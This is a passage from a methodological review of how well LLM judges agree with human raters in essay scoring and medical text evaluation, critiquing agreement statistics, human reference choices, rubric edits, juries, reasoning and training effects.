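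The review counts 13 studies with no human validators, but some of these may have used human raters without saying how many. Its tables name 12 of the 13, and for seven of those they list the number of validators as "not specified". Studies that reported human involvement used a median of three people. The review found no bias testing in 36 of the 49 studies. Only one study tested whether the judge preferred longer texts, and none tested whether it could tell minor errors from life-threatening ones.

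### Why the essay results don't fit on the same scale

The best model in Kucia and colleagues' study reached a QWK of 0.60 on holistic essay scores, well below the median kappa of 0.78 in medicine. This gap doesn't show that LLMs judge medical text better than essays, because the scales and statistics differ. Most of the medical studies that report kappa used categories, often only two, while essay raters use scales with six or more points. Unlike ordinary kappa, QWK also gives partial credit for near misses.

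The level of agreement can look high or low depending on the statistic used. In the Finnish geography examination, GPT-4o's marks had a correlation of 0.87 with the official grades, far above the medical median of 0.69. But only 23% of its marks matched the official grade exactly, far below the lowest raw agreement in medicine.

The texts and the raters differ too. In medical studies, the model judges mostly rate text written by other models, and researchers sometimes make some of it deliberately bad, which widens the range of quality and raises correlations. In essay studies, they rate people's work, often from a class where nearly everyone did well. Medical researchers also often write criteria for the study and train the raters to use them, whereas many essay studies use marks from routine teaching. None of the studies described here had the same judges rate both essays and medical text,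 which would be the most direct way to compare the two fields.

### What the correction for chance takes away

*DischargeSim* (2025) tested LLMs that explain discharge instructions to simulated patients. A nurse and a physician compared two explanations in each of 49 cases, and an LLM judge's preference was inferred from its ratings of the same explanations. The judge agreed with the experts 79.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.591. The two experts agreed with each other 85.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.715.

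Li and colleagues cite this gap as an example of what happens when one label dominates, but the published figures point to a different explanation. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the chance agreement:

Pₑ = (Pₒ − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.796 − 0.591) / (1 − 0.591) ≈ 0.50

Chance agreement of 0.50 is expected if the raters chose each explanation about half the time. If they had chosen one explanation much more often, chance agreement would have been higher and the gap wider.

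*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on three general benchmarks and found a larger gap. On MT-Bench, where people had compared pairs of chatbot answers, raw agreement exceeded kappa by an average of 39 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, at 0.51, but its raw agreement was 0.85.

The correction for chance probably explains less than half of that gap. The judges' raw agreement on MT-Bench averaged 83%. With two equally common labels, this would give a kappa of 0.66, a gap of only 17 points. But Norman and colleagues calculated raw agreement without the comparisons that people had called a tie, and they seem to have included those comparisons when calculating kappa. Ties are hard to match, and counting them also lowers human–human agreement on MT-Bench considerably.

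Norman and colleagues attribute the large gap to MT-Bench's balanced mix of labels, but balanced labels lower chance agreement instead of raising it. On RewardBench, where every pair has a preferred answer, the average gap was only 10 points. Raw agreement there averaged 91%, so correcting for chance would account for about 9 of those 10 points.

Agreement depends heavily on the test, even when the judge and the statistic stay the same. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.49 on MT-Bench and 0.88 on JudgeBench. JudgeBench's labels show which answer is objectively correct, while MT-Bench's record people's preferences, which vary more from person to person.

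### Is there a better statistic than QWK?

Researchers now debate which statistic to use for essays. In *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, Albatarni and Elsayed (2026) examined how QWK responds to dataset size, uneven score distributions and the range of the scale. They used a public essay collection and artificial data, and found cases in which QWK was unstable or misleading. Doewes and colleagues had raised similar objections in 2023. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) adds that the squared penalty is the same everywhere on the scale, whatever each score means in the rubric. A one-point error that fails a student therefore counts the same as one between two good grades.

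Albatarni and Elsayed recommend variants of Gwet's AC2. The common form of AC2, which *PrivDev* (2026) also uses to measure agreement on privacy labels for software, gives the same partial credit for near misses as QWK. However, QWK's estimate of chance agreement is higher when the scores are close together, while AC2's is higher when they are spread out. The next table applies both statistics to a judge that scores each of ten essays exactly one point too low.

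| Human scores | QWK | AC2, scale from 1 to 5 | AC2, scale from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

AC2 is steadier than QWK when the spread of the human scores changes, which supports the recommendation. But it greatly overstates the agreement of a judge that never gives the right score. It rises further if the scale allows scores up to 10 that nobody uses, while QWK stays the same. Replacing QWK with ordinary AC2 would therefore reduce one weakness but introduce others, though the variants that Albatarni and Elsayed have in mind may behave differently.

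### Which humans count as the reference

In *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, 2025), GPT-4 Turbo and four medical experts compared the same 246 pairs of short medical summaries, choosing the better summary in each pair or calling a tie. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with the experts depended greatly on how the researchers combined the experts' verdicts.

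| Human reference | Agreement with GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|
| At least one of the four experts | 83% |
| Majority of the four experts | 51% |
| Majority of three experts, averaged over the four possible groups | 47% |
| One expert at a time | 37% to 51% |

A judge that picked among the three answers at random would match at least one expert on 60% to 76% of the pairs, which is not far below the figure of 83%. All four experts gave the same verdict on 19% of the pairs, and a random answer matches that verdict a third of the time. Exactly three agreed on another 35%, where a random answer matches at least one expert two thirds of the time. On the remaining 46%, it matches at least one expert two thirds of the time if the experts used two of the answers, and always if they used all three. A random judge would match the majority on only 33% of the pairs.

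Chen and colleagues also ran a fairer test. They left out one expert at a time and compared both that expert and GPT-4 Turbo with the majority of the other three. The experts matched that majority 45% of the time on average, and GPT-4 Turbo matched it 47% of the time. By this test GPT-4 Turbo was about as good as an expert, but that is a low standard because the experts barely agreed with each other on which summaries were better. Their average kappa ranged from 0.04 to 0.24 across the five datasets.

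The leave-one-out result suggests that replacing one of these experts with GPT-4 Turbo would hardly have changed how often the panel agreed. This is a much weaker claim than the one a reader would probably draw from the 83% alone, that GPT-4 Turbo was a reliable judge of medical summaries.

### Best results and small samples

As in essay scoring, the figures in reviews of medical studies depend on which results researchers choose to report. Li and colleagues mention a study in which Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts, but only 0.24 when the researchers had altered the concepts. The kappa range they report starts at 0.59, so it leaves out the 0.24. Their highest correlation, 0.94, is for only one of five qualities that the judge rated.

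Picking the best of several judges can raise the reported agreement by luck alone. Suppose ten judges would each agree with human raters on 80% of items in the long run, and a study tests them on 50 items. If their errors are independent, the best judge will score about 88% on average. Real judges often make the same mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller, but trying several prompts for each judge adds more chances for a lucky result. Testing the chosen judge and prompt on new items removes this bias.

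Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a judge is better or worse than a human. The percentages in *DischargeSim* are consistent with 39 agreements out of 49 for the judge and 42 out of 49 for the experts, a difference of three cases. A rough 95% confidence interval for the judge's kappa of 0.591 runs from 0.37 to 0.82, or from "fair" to "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale. Narrowing the interval to about ±0.1 would take around 250 independent verdicts. Several of the medical comparisons, including those in MedHELM and the Wisconsin study, use fewer than 60 texts.

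### What a sound comparison has to report

A judge's agreement with human raters means little unless the study also reports how well the raters agree with each other, using the same statistic. *DischargeBench* (2026), another test of LLMs that explain discharge instructions, measures both with rank correlation and AC2. Its human figure comes from only twenty cases that more than one physician rated, but readers can compare the two figures on the same measures. Studies should also compare the judge and each human rater with the same kind of reference, such as the majority of the remaining raters.

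Researchers need to report how many people rated each item, what training they had and how they settled disagreements. The MedJUDGE framework recommends adding experts until each new one changes the agreement figure by less than 0.05. This is more sensible than a fixed number, since a panel that agrees well needs fewer members than one that agrees less, such as Chen and colleagues' four experts.

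Studies should also state how they calculated the statistic, because the ICC has several versions and researchers treat ties and abstentions differently when they calculate kappa. They should report the average gap between judge and humans alongside any of these figures, because some of them don't reflect it at all. Confidence intervals should account for the dependence between verdicts about the same essay or patient.

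Researchers should also report every judge and prompt they tried and which data they used to choose among them. The MedJUDGE review found that 40% of the studies it covered did not publish their prompts, so nobody else can repeat those tests exactly.

Agreement figures are easier to compare if researchers publish the score that each rater and each judge gave to each item. Readers can then calculate whichever statistic they need, see how common each label was and test the judge against a different human reference. When the texts must stay private, as with many patient records, researchers can often still publish the scores.

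## What raises and lowers a judge's agreement with humans

The effect of a rubric, a model or a jury is easiest to see when researchers change only that one thing and keep the texts and human scores the same. Many claims about what improves a judge come instead from comparing studies or criteria that differ in several ways at once. The table ranks nine factors by how strongly the evidence supports their described effects, from strongest to weakest.

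| Factor | Effect on agreement with humans | Main kind of evidence | Domains | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | often large, but size and age don't predict it | experiments | writing, education, medicine | strong |
| Juries | better than the average member, seldom better than the best | experiments | medicine, general benchmarks | strong |
| Scored examples | usually higher, depending on judge and task | experiments | writing, education, medicine | fairly strong |
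| Training on human scores | higher, mostly for weak judges | experiments with few models | writing, medicine | moderate |
| One request per criterion | usually higher | one main experiment | writing, instruction following | moderate |
| Longer rubrics and scale descriptions | higher in some studies, lower in others | experiments | writing, medicine | conflicting |
| Reasoning before scoring | higher on general benchmarks, mixed in medicine | experiments and model comparisons | general benchmarks, medicine | conflicting |
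| More specific criteria | higher | comparisons between criteria | education, medicine | weak on cause |
| Judge and text from the same model | sometimes lower | mostly observation | medicine | weak |

### Scored examples and separate requests

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, on three ASAP essay tasks with human scores for 13 traits in total. In the first version of the prompt, the judge scored all of an essay's traits in one request. In the second, it scored each trait in a separate request. The third also added background on the task and three scored essays, one weak, one middling and one strong. The table shows the number of traits on which each change significantly raised or lowered Kendall's tau between the judge's scores and the human ones.

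| Change | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate requests instead of one | 6 higher, 4 lower | 11 higher, 0 lower |
| Background and three examples added | 13 higher, 0 lower | 2 higher, 3 lower |

The examples helped GPT-4o on every trait but did little for Llama. GPT-4o started with lower agreement, and with examples it came within 0.02 of Llama's agreement without them on all 13 traits. Perhaps Llama was already close to the highest agreement that the human scores allowed.

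Separate requests made a much larger difference on a second task, in which the judges answered yes-or-no questions about whether a text followed each part of an instruction. Tau rose from 0.17 to 0.46 for GPT-4o and from 0.17 to 0.45 for Llama. When the judges answered all the questions at once, they answered "yes" to nearly all of them. Scoring competencies separately also reduced the halo effect in Sunkavalli's audit.

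Adding examples to these yes-or-no questions did not clearly help. The examples came from other instructions with other questions, whereas the example essays answered the same task as the essay being scored. This difference may explain some of the conflict between earlier studies. Examples clearly helped GPT-4o mark the Israeli biology answers, where they showed the rubric elements it had to find. In the Essen audit, they helped every judge choose between discharge summaries but had mixed effects on error detection. In Wisconsin, they lowered GPT-4o's ICC. The evidence for examples is strongest in school work, where a teacher can take them from the same assignment.

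### Longer rubrics and descriptions of the scale

Earlier results on longer instructions conflict. In Kucia and colleagues' study, a full rubric helped the best judge on one essay collection and hurt it on two others. The Essen codebook rules increased every judge's scoring error, but a structured rubric helped every model that marked the Linux examinations.

*Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge* (Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues, March 2026) examined one part of the rubric, the descriptions of the scores. Six models summarised the Russian records of 30 patients for a radiologist about to read an abdominal scan, and groups of three radiologists agreed on scores for each of the 180 summaries. Six open-weight judges then scored the summaries for relevance, completeness, redundancy, structure and language, using three kinds of prompt. One gave only the range of the scale, another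 described its lowest and highest scores, and the third described every score.

None of the six judges agreed best with the radiologists when every score was described. Kendall's W with the radiologists averaged 0.61 with no descriptions, 0.62 with only the lowest and highest scores described, and 0.59 with every score described. Borisov and colleagues suggest that long descriptions confuse the judge, so it lowers the score whenever a summary lacks one of the listed features.

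They overstate the agreement by calling it moderate to high. With only two sets of scores, the judge's and the radiologists', W is 0.5 when the rankings are unrelated, and 2W − 1 gives their rank correlation. The three averages therefore correspond to correlations of about 0.23, 0.24 and 0.18. (The study's significance threshold, about 0.59, fits two sets of 180 scores.) The drop with full descriptions is fairly consistent across judges, but all six judged the same summaries of 30 patients' records, so it may not hold elsewhere.

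The number of points on the scale had no clear effect either, but larger scales sometimes produced odd scores. One judge scored the completeness of the same summary 3 out of 4, 4 out of 5, 6 out of 7 and 4 out of 10, although it listed the same faults each time.

Detailed instructions may still make a judge more consistent. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, added typing errors, line breaks and synonyms to prompts and measured how much the judge's precision varied between versions. This variation measures only consistency, not agreement with humans, and they treat up to 0.10 as acceptable. When GPT-4o rated how natural chatbot replies sounded, the variation fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with a more detailed prompt, and to 0.01 when the model also reasoned step by step. For GPT-4o mini, however, adding reasoning to the detailed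 prompt raised the variation from 0.21 to 0.47.

### Clarifying a rubric without human scores

If several judges interpret a rubric differently, their disagreements might show which parts are unclear. A model could then rewrite those parts without new human scores. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this idea in October 2026 with five judges: Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

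They used three public collections with human ratings. SummEval contains news summaries that experts scored from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The HealthBench items are physicians' verdicts on whether a reply met a criterion. USR contains chatbot replies from conversations about given facts, rated on six qualities. The procedure had four steps:

1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split each rubric into separate clauses. For HealthBench, the 34 existing criteria served as the clauses.
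2. The five judges applied every clause to a fifth of the texts.
3. A fixed rule selected the clauses on which pairs of judges disagreed most often, up to five per rubric and never more than half of them.
4. The editor rewrote each selected clause after seeing the texts that had divided the judges and the judges' reasons. It also attached examples of a pass and a fail if there were texts on which all five judges had agreed.

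The judges then scored the remaining texts with the original and the rewritten rubrics. Almost any edit that adds examples might raise agreement, so Han and Kim also made a control version. For this version, the editor made the same kind of edits to clauses chosen at random from those the rule had not selected. The rule-based and control versions each had 23 rewritten clauses across the three collections. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and tests before the evaluation but registered the plan only in their own records.

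In the table, agreement with humans is given as Kendall's tau for SummEval, macro-F1 for HealthBench and rank correlation for USR, each calculated from the five judges' combined scores.

| Collection | Rubric | Alpha among judges | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| | disputed clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| | random other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |
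| HealthBench | original | 0.375 | 0.681 |
| | disputed clauses rewritten | 0.362 | 0.659 |
| | random other clauses rewritten | 0.359 | 0.665 |
| USR | original | 0.659 | 0.730 |
| | disputed clauses rewritten | 0.685 | 0.735 |
| | random other clauses rewritten | 0.678 | 0.748 |

On SummEval, rewriting the disputed clauses raised alpha among the judges by 0.069 (95% confidence interval 0.046 to 0.092), while rewriting other clauses did not. The judges had therefore been reading the disputed clauses differently. But agreement with the experts did not improve. It changed by −0.007 (interval −0.037 to 0.021), so a small gain or loss is still possible. On HealthBench and USR, no change met the researchers' criteria for an effect. The HealthBench test was weak because the rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of the items.

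The editor could make a clause clearer, but it had no data on how the human raters had understood it. Suppose a rubric asks whether a summary covers "the important points", and the judges disagree about summaries that omit one minor fact. The editor might specify that any omission is a fail. All five judges would then fail those summaries, even if the human raters had accepted them.

On all three collections, agreement with humans was slightly higher after rewriting the random control clauses than after rewriting the disputed ones, though each difference could be due to chance. More of the control clauses received examples (16 of the 23, against 12 of the disputed ones), which may have helped the control, because a text could serve as an example only if the judges were unanimous about it. The editor and three of the five judges were Claude models, so other panels might respond differently.

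### Why consensus is not evidence of correctness

Judges can agree with each other because they are all correct or because they share a mistake. Under one HealthBench criterion, a reply passes only if it does not ask the user for more information. In a trial before the main test, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed a reply that only asked for more information. Haiku's explanation correctly stated that the reply failed, but its verdict was "met".

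Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026). Three people and five judges rated 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. When they rated whether the language was acceptable, the average correlation was 0.36 between two judges and also between two humans, but only 0.21 between a judge and a human. When they rated whether an answer met the checkable requirements of the task, the average correlation between a judge and a human was 0.42, much closer to the 0.47 between two humans.

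*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined the most confident errors of Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers, on seven sets of essays, dialogues and other texts. Three LLM judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts on these items, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Some of these "errors" may be debatable, because human raters had disagreed on most of the items, but the judges still agreed with one another on them.

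### Juries

Shared mistakes limit what a jury can add. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measures this for a panel of nine judges on about 1,000 items. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors and k is the number of judges, the number of independent votes is roughly:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

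The Indian study shows the benefits and limits of averaging. Mukherjee and colleagues report angles between sets of scores, and the cosine of each angle is the correlation. In the next table, the reference is the average of two human raters' scores, and the last column shows how well the third rater matched it.

| Criterion | Average single judge | Best single judge | Five judges averaged | Third human |
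|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the task's requirements | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Acceptable language | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The jury was much better than the average judge on every criterion and better than the best judge on two. On the two more subjective criteria it did worse than a single human, and Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that adding more similar judges, however many, would not bring it up to that level.

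By contrast, no jury in Rao and Callison-Burch's tests was significantly more accurate than the best single judge. The measure may partly explain the difference. Averaging the judges' scores tends to raise a correlation because an average can fall between two scores, but Rao and Callison-Burch took the jury's median and counted exact matches. Juries also brought little or no gain in the Essen audit, the Rwandan study and the psychosis study. A jury is therefore useful mainly when there are too few human scores to identify the best judge.

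### Specific criteria and who writes them

In the studies covered in earlier sections, judges usually agreed with humans more on criteria that named something visible, such as a referral to a doctor, than on broad ones. This pattern is consistent in medicine and fairly common in examinations. But the criteria also differed in subject and in how often texts met them, so none of these studies isolates the effect of specificity.

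Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, used the most specific criteria of all, with separate rubrics for each of 823 clinical encounters (736 real and 87 synthetic). They tested Hyperscribe, a program that turns recordings of consultations into entries in the patient's record. For every encounter, two clinicians each picked the best and worst of several notes and wrote a rubric, a weighted list of things a good note should contain. OpenAI's o3 wrote a third rubric. An LLM then used all three rubrics to score ten notes from each of seven versions of the program.

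The researchers ranked the ten notes by each rubric and compared the rankings. For the first four versions, the median tau was 0.47 to 0.57 between two clinicians' rubrics and 0.34 to 0.44 between a clinician's rubric and o3's. For the last three versions, it was 0.38 to 0.43 between two clinicians' rubrics and 0.42 to 0.46 between a clinician's and o3's, so o3's rubrics now agreed with clinicians' about as closely as clinicians' agreed with each other. Each o3 rubric cost about 2 cents, compared with $29.50 for a clinician's.

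The LLM did all the scoring, so these figures compare rubrics rather than human and LLM scores. Any tendency in its scoring affected all three rankings and could have made them more alike. The clinicians' rubrics also passed only if the LLM always scored the clinician's best note above the worst one. Of the 5,797 rubrics created, 3,060 passed, so the study left out many cases where the LLM's scores did not match the clinician's view.

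Shah and colleagues give two reasons for the catching up. As the program improved, the median score rose from 84% to about 95%, which made the notes harder to rank and lowered agreement between the clinicians' rubrics. They also think that o3's rubrics got better. But o3 apparently wrote only one rubric per encounter, so its rubrics would have been the same for all seven versions. More likely, the later notes differed in ways that o3's rubrics happened to capture. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, funded the clinicians' work and employs several of the authors.

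The study had no general rubric for comparison, so it can't show whether case-specific criteria raise agreement. An experiment could test this by having the same clinicians and judges score the same notes with both kinds of rubric.

Agreement among the human raters may matter as much as the wording. On the instruction-following task, Huynh and colleagues found a tau of 0.79 between GPT-4o's overall scores and the human average when all three raters gave the same score, 0.56 when two agreed and 0.22 when all three differed. The pattern was clear on only one of the three tasks and was much weaker for essays.

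### Newer models and reasoning

Models given the same texts and instructions can differ greatly in how much they agree with humans, as the Paris examination showed. But newer or larger models are not reliably better. Choi and colleagues found that small changes in the wording of text-based tasks affected larger models less, but these models' ratings were not consistently closer to human ones. When Rao and Callison-Burch replaced their three LLM judges with more expensive models from the same companies, the new judges still repeated 95% of Jev's most confident errors.

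Reasoning has helped most on general benchmarks. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared versions of Qwen3 with and without reasoning on M-RewardBench, a multilingual test of judges. The average score was 84.5 with reasoning and 75.6 without it, and examples and rubrics did not close the gap.

The medical results are less clear. Reasoning may have helped the best judge in the Wisconsin study, but it brought no consistent gain in the Essen study. When Rao and Callison-Burch asked their judges for high reasoning effort, the judges repeated 97% of Jev's errors, up from 96%.

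Han and Kim also tried HealthBench's official grading prompt, which has the judge explain its decision before giving a verdict. Macro-F1 was 0.062 lower than with the original rubric (95% confidence interval 0.035 to 0.088), though the prompts also differed in other ways. Reasoning probably helps more when a judge can check its answer, as in mathematics, than when it must predict how strict a physician would be.

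### Training on human scores

Training clearly helped a small Llama model in Wisconsin and probably helped Gemma score the TOEFL essays. Mukherjee and colleagues found a much smaller benefit when they used human ratings to train three open-weight models to rate health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Training raised the models' average correlation with the human ratings only from 0.08 to 0.13, and putting examples in the prompt without any training raised it to 0.12. The best result, 0.18, came from one trained model that also received human-rated examples in its prompt. Training mostly made the models use more of the scale, which a simple correction of the scores could also have done. Their scores were about a third as spread out as the human scores before training and slightly more spread out than the human scores afterward.

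Perplexity's Decider is a version of Qwen3.8 27B trained on about 626,000 examples to choose among fixed answers. On the ELLIPSE essays, it matched the rounded human score for 51% of trait scores, about as often as one human rater matched the others. The three main LLM judges did so for 14% to 30%. Rao and Callison-Burch can't explain the difference. Part of the reason may be that the LLM judges were more severe. They almost never gave a 4 or 5, while 36% of the human scores were 4 or 5. On several other sets of texts, the Decider was no better than the LLM judges.

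There is weaker evidence that training a model further in the language of the texts raises its agreement with humans. Borisov and colleagues compared Qwen3 with T-Pro 2.0, a version with extra training in Russian. T-Pro agreed with the radiologists better overall on the four-, five- and seven-point scales but worse on the ten-point scale, which contradicts the paper's statement that it did better on every criterion and scale.

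### Judges that rate text from their own model

Evidence on self-preference comes mainly from medicine, and it conflicts. Commercial models ranked their own clinical answers higher than other judges did, but the judges in the South African and Wisconsin studies showed no such bias. The German flashcard study reported a bias but did not account for how lenient each judge was overall.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether judges favored health advice written by models from their own family. Two of the three models that wrote the advice came from the same families as some of the judges. For each question, the researchers measured how far a judge rated its own family's answer above or below the other answers, then subtracted the same difference for the human raters and for the other judges. The remaining difference was at most 0.035 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance.

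The judging format may explain part of the conflict, because the bias was clearest when judges ranked whole answers against each other without a reference answer. Students wrote nearly all the texts in the writing and education studies, so those studies can't show whether a judge would favour an essay that a student produced with the same model.
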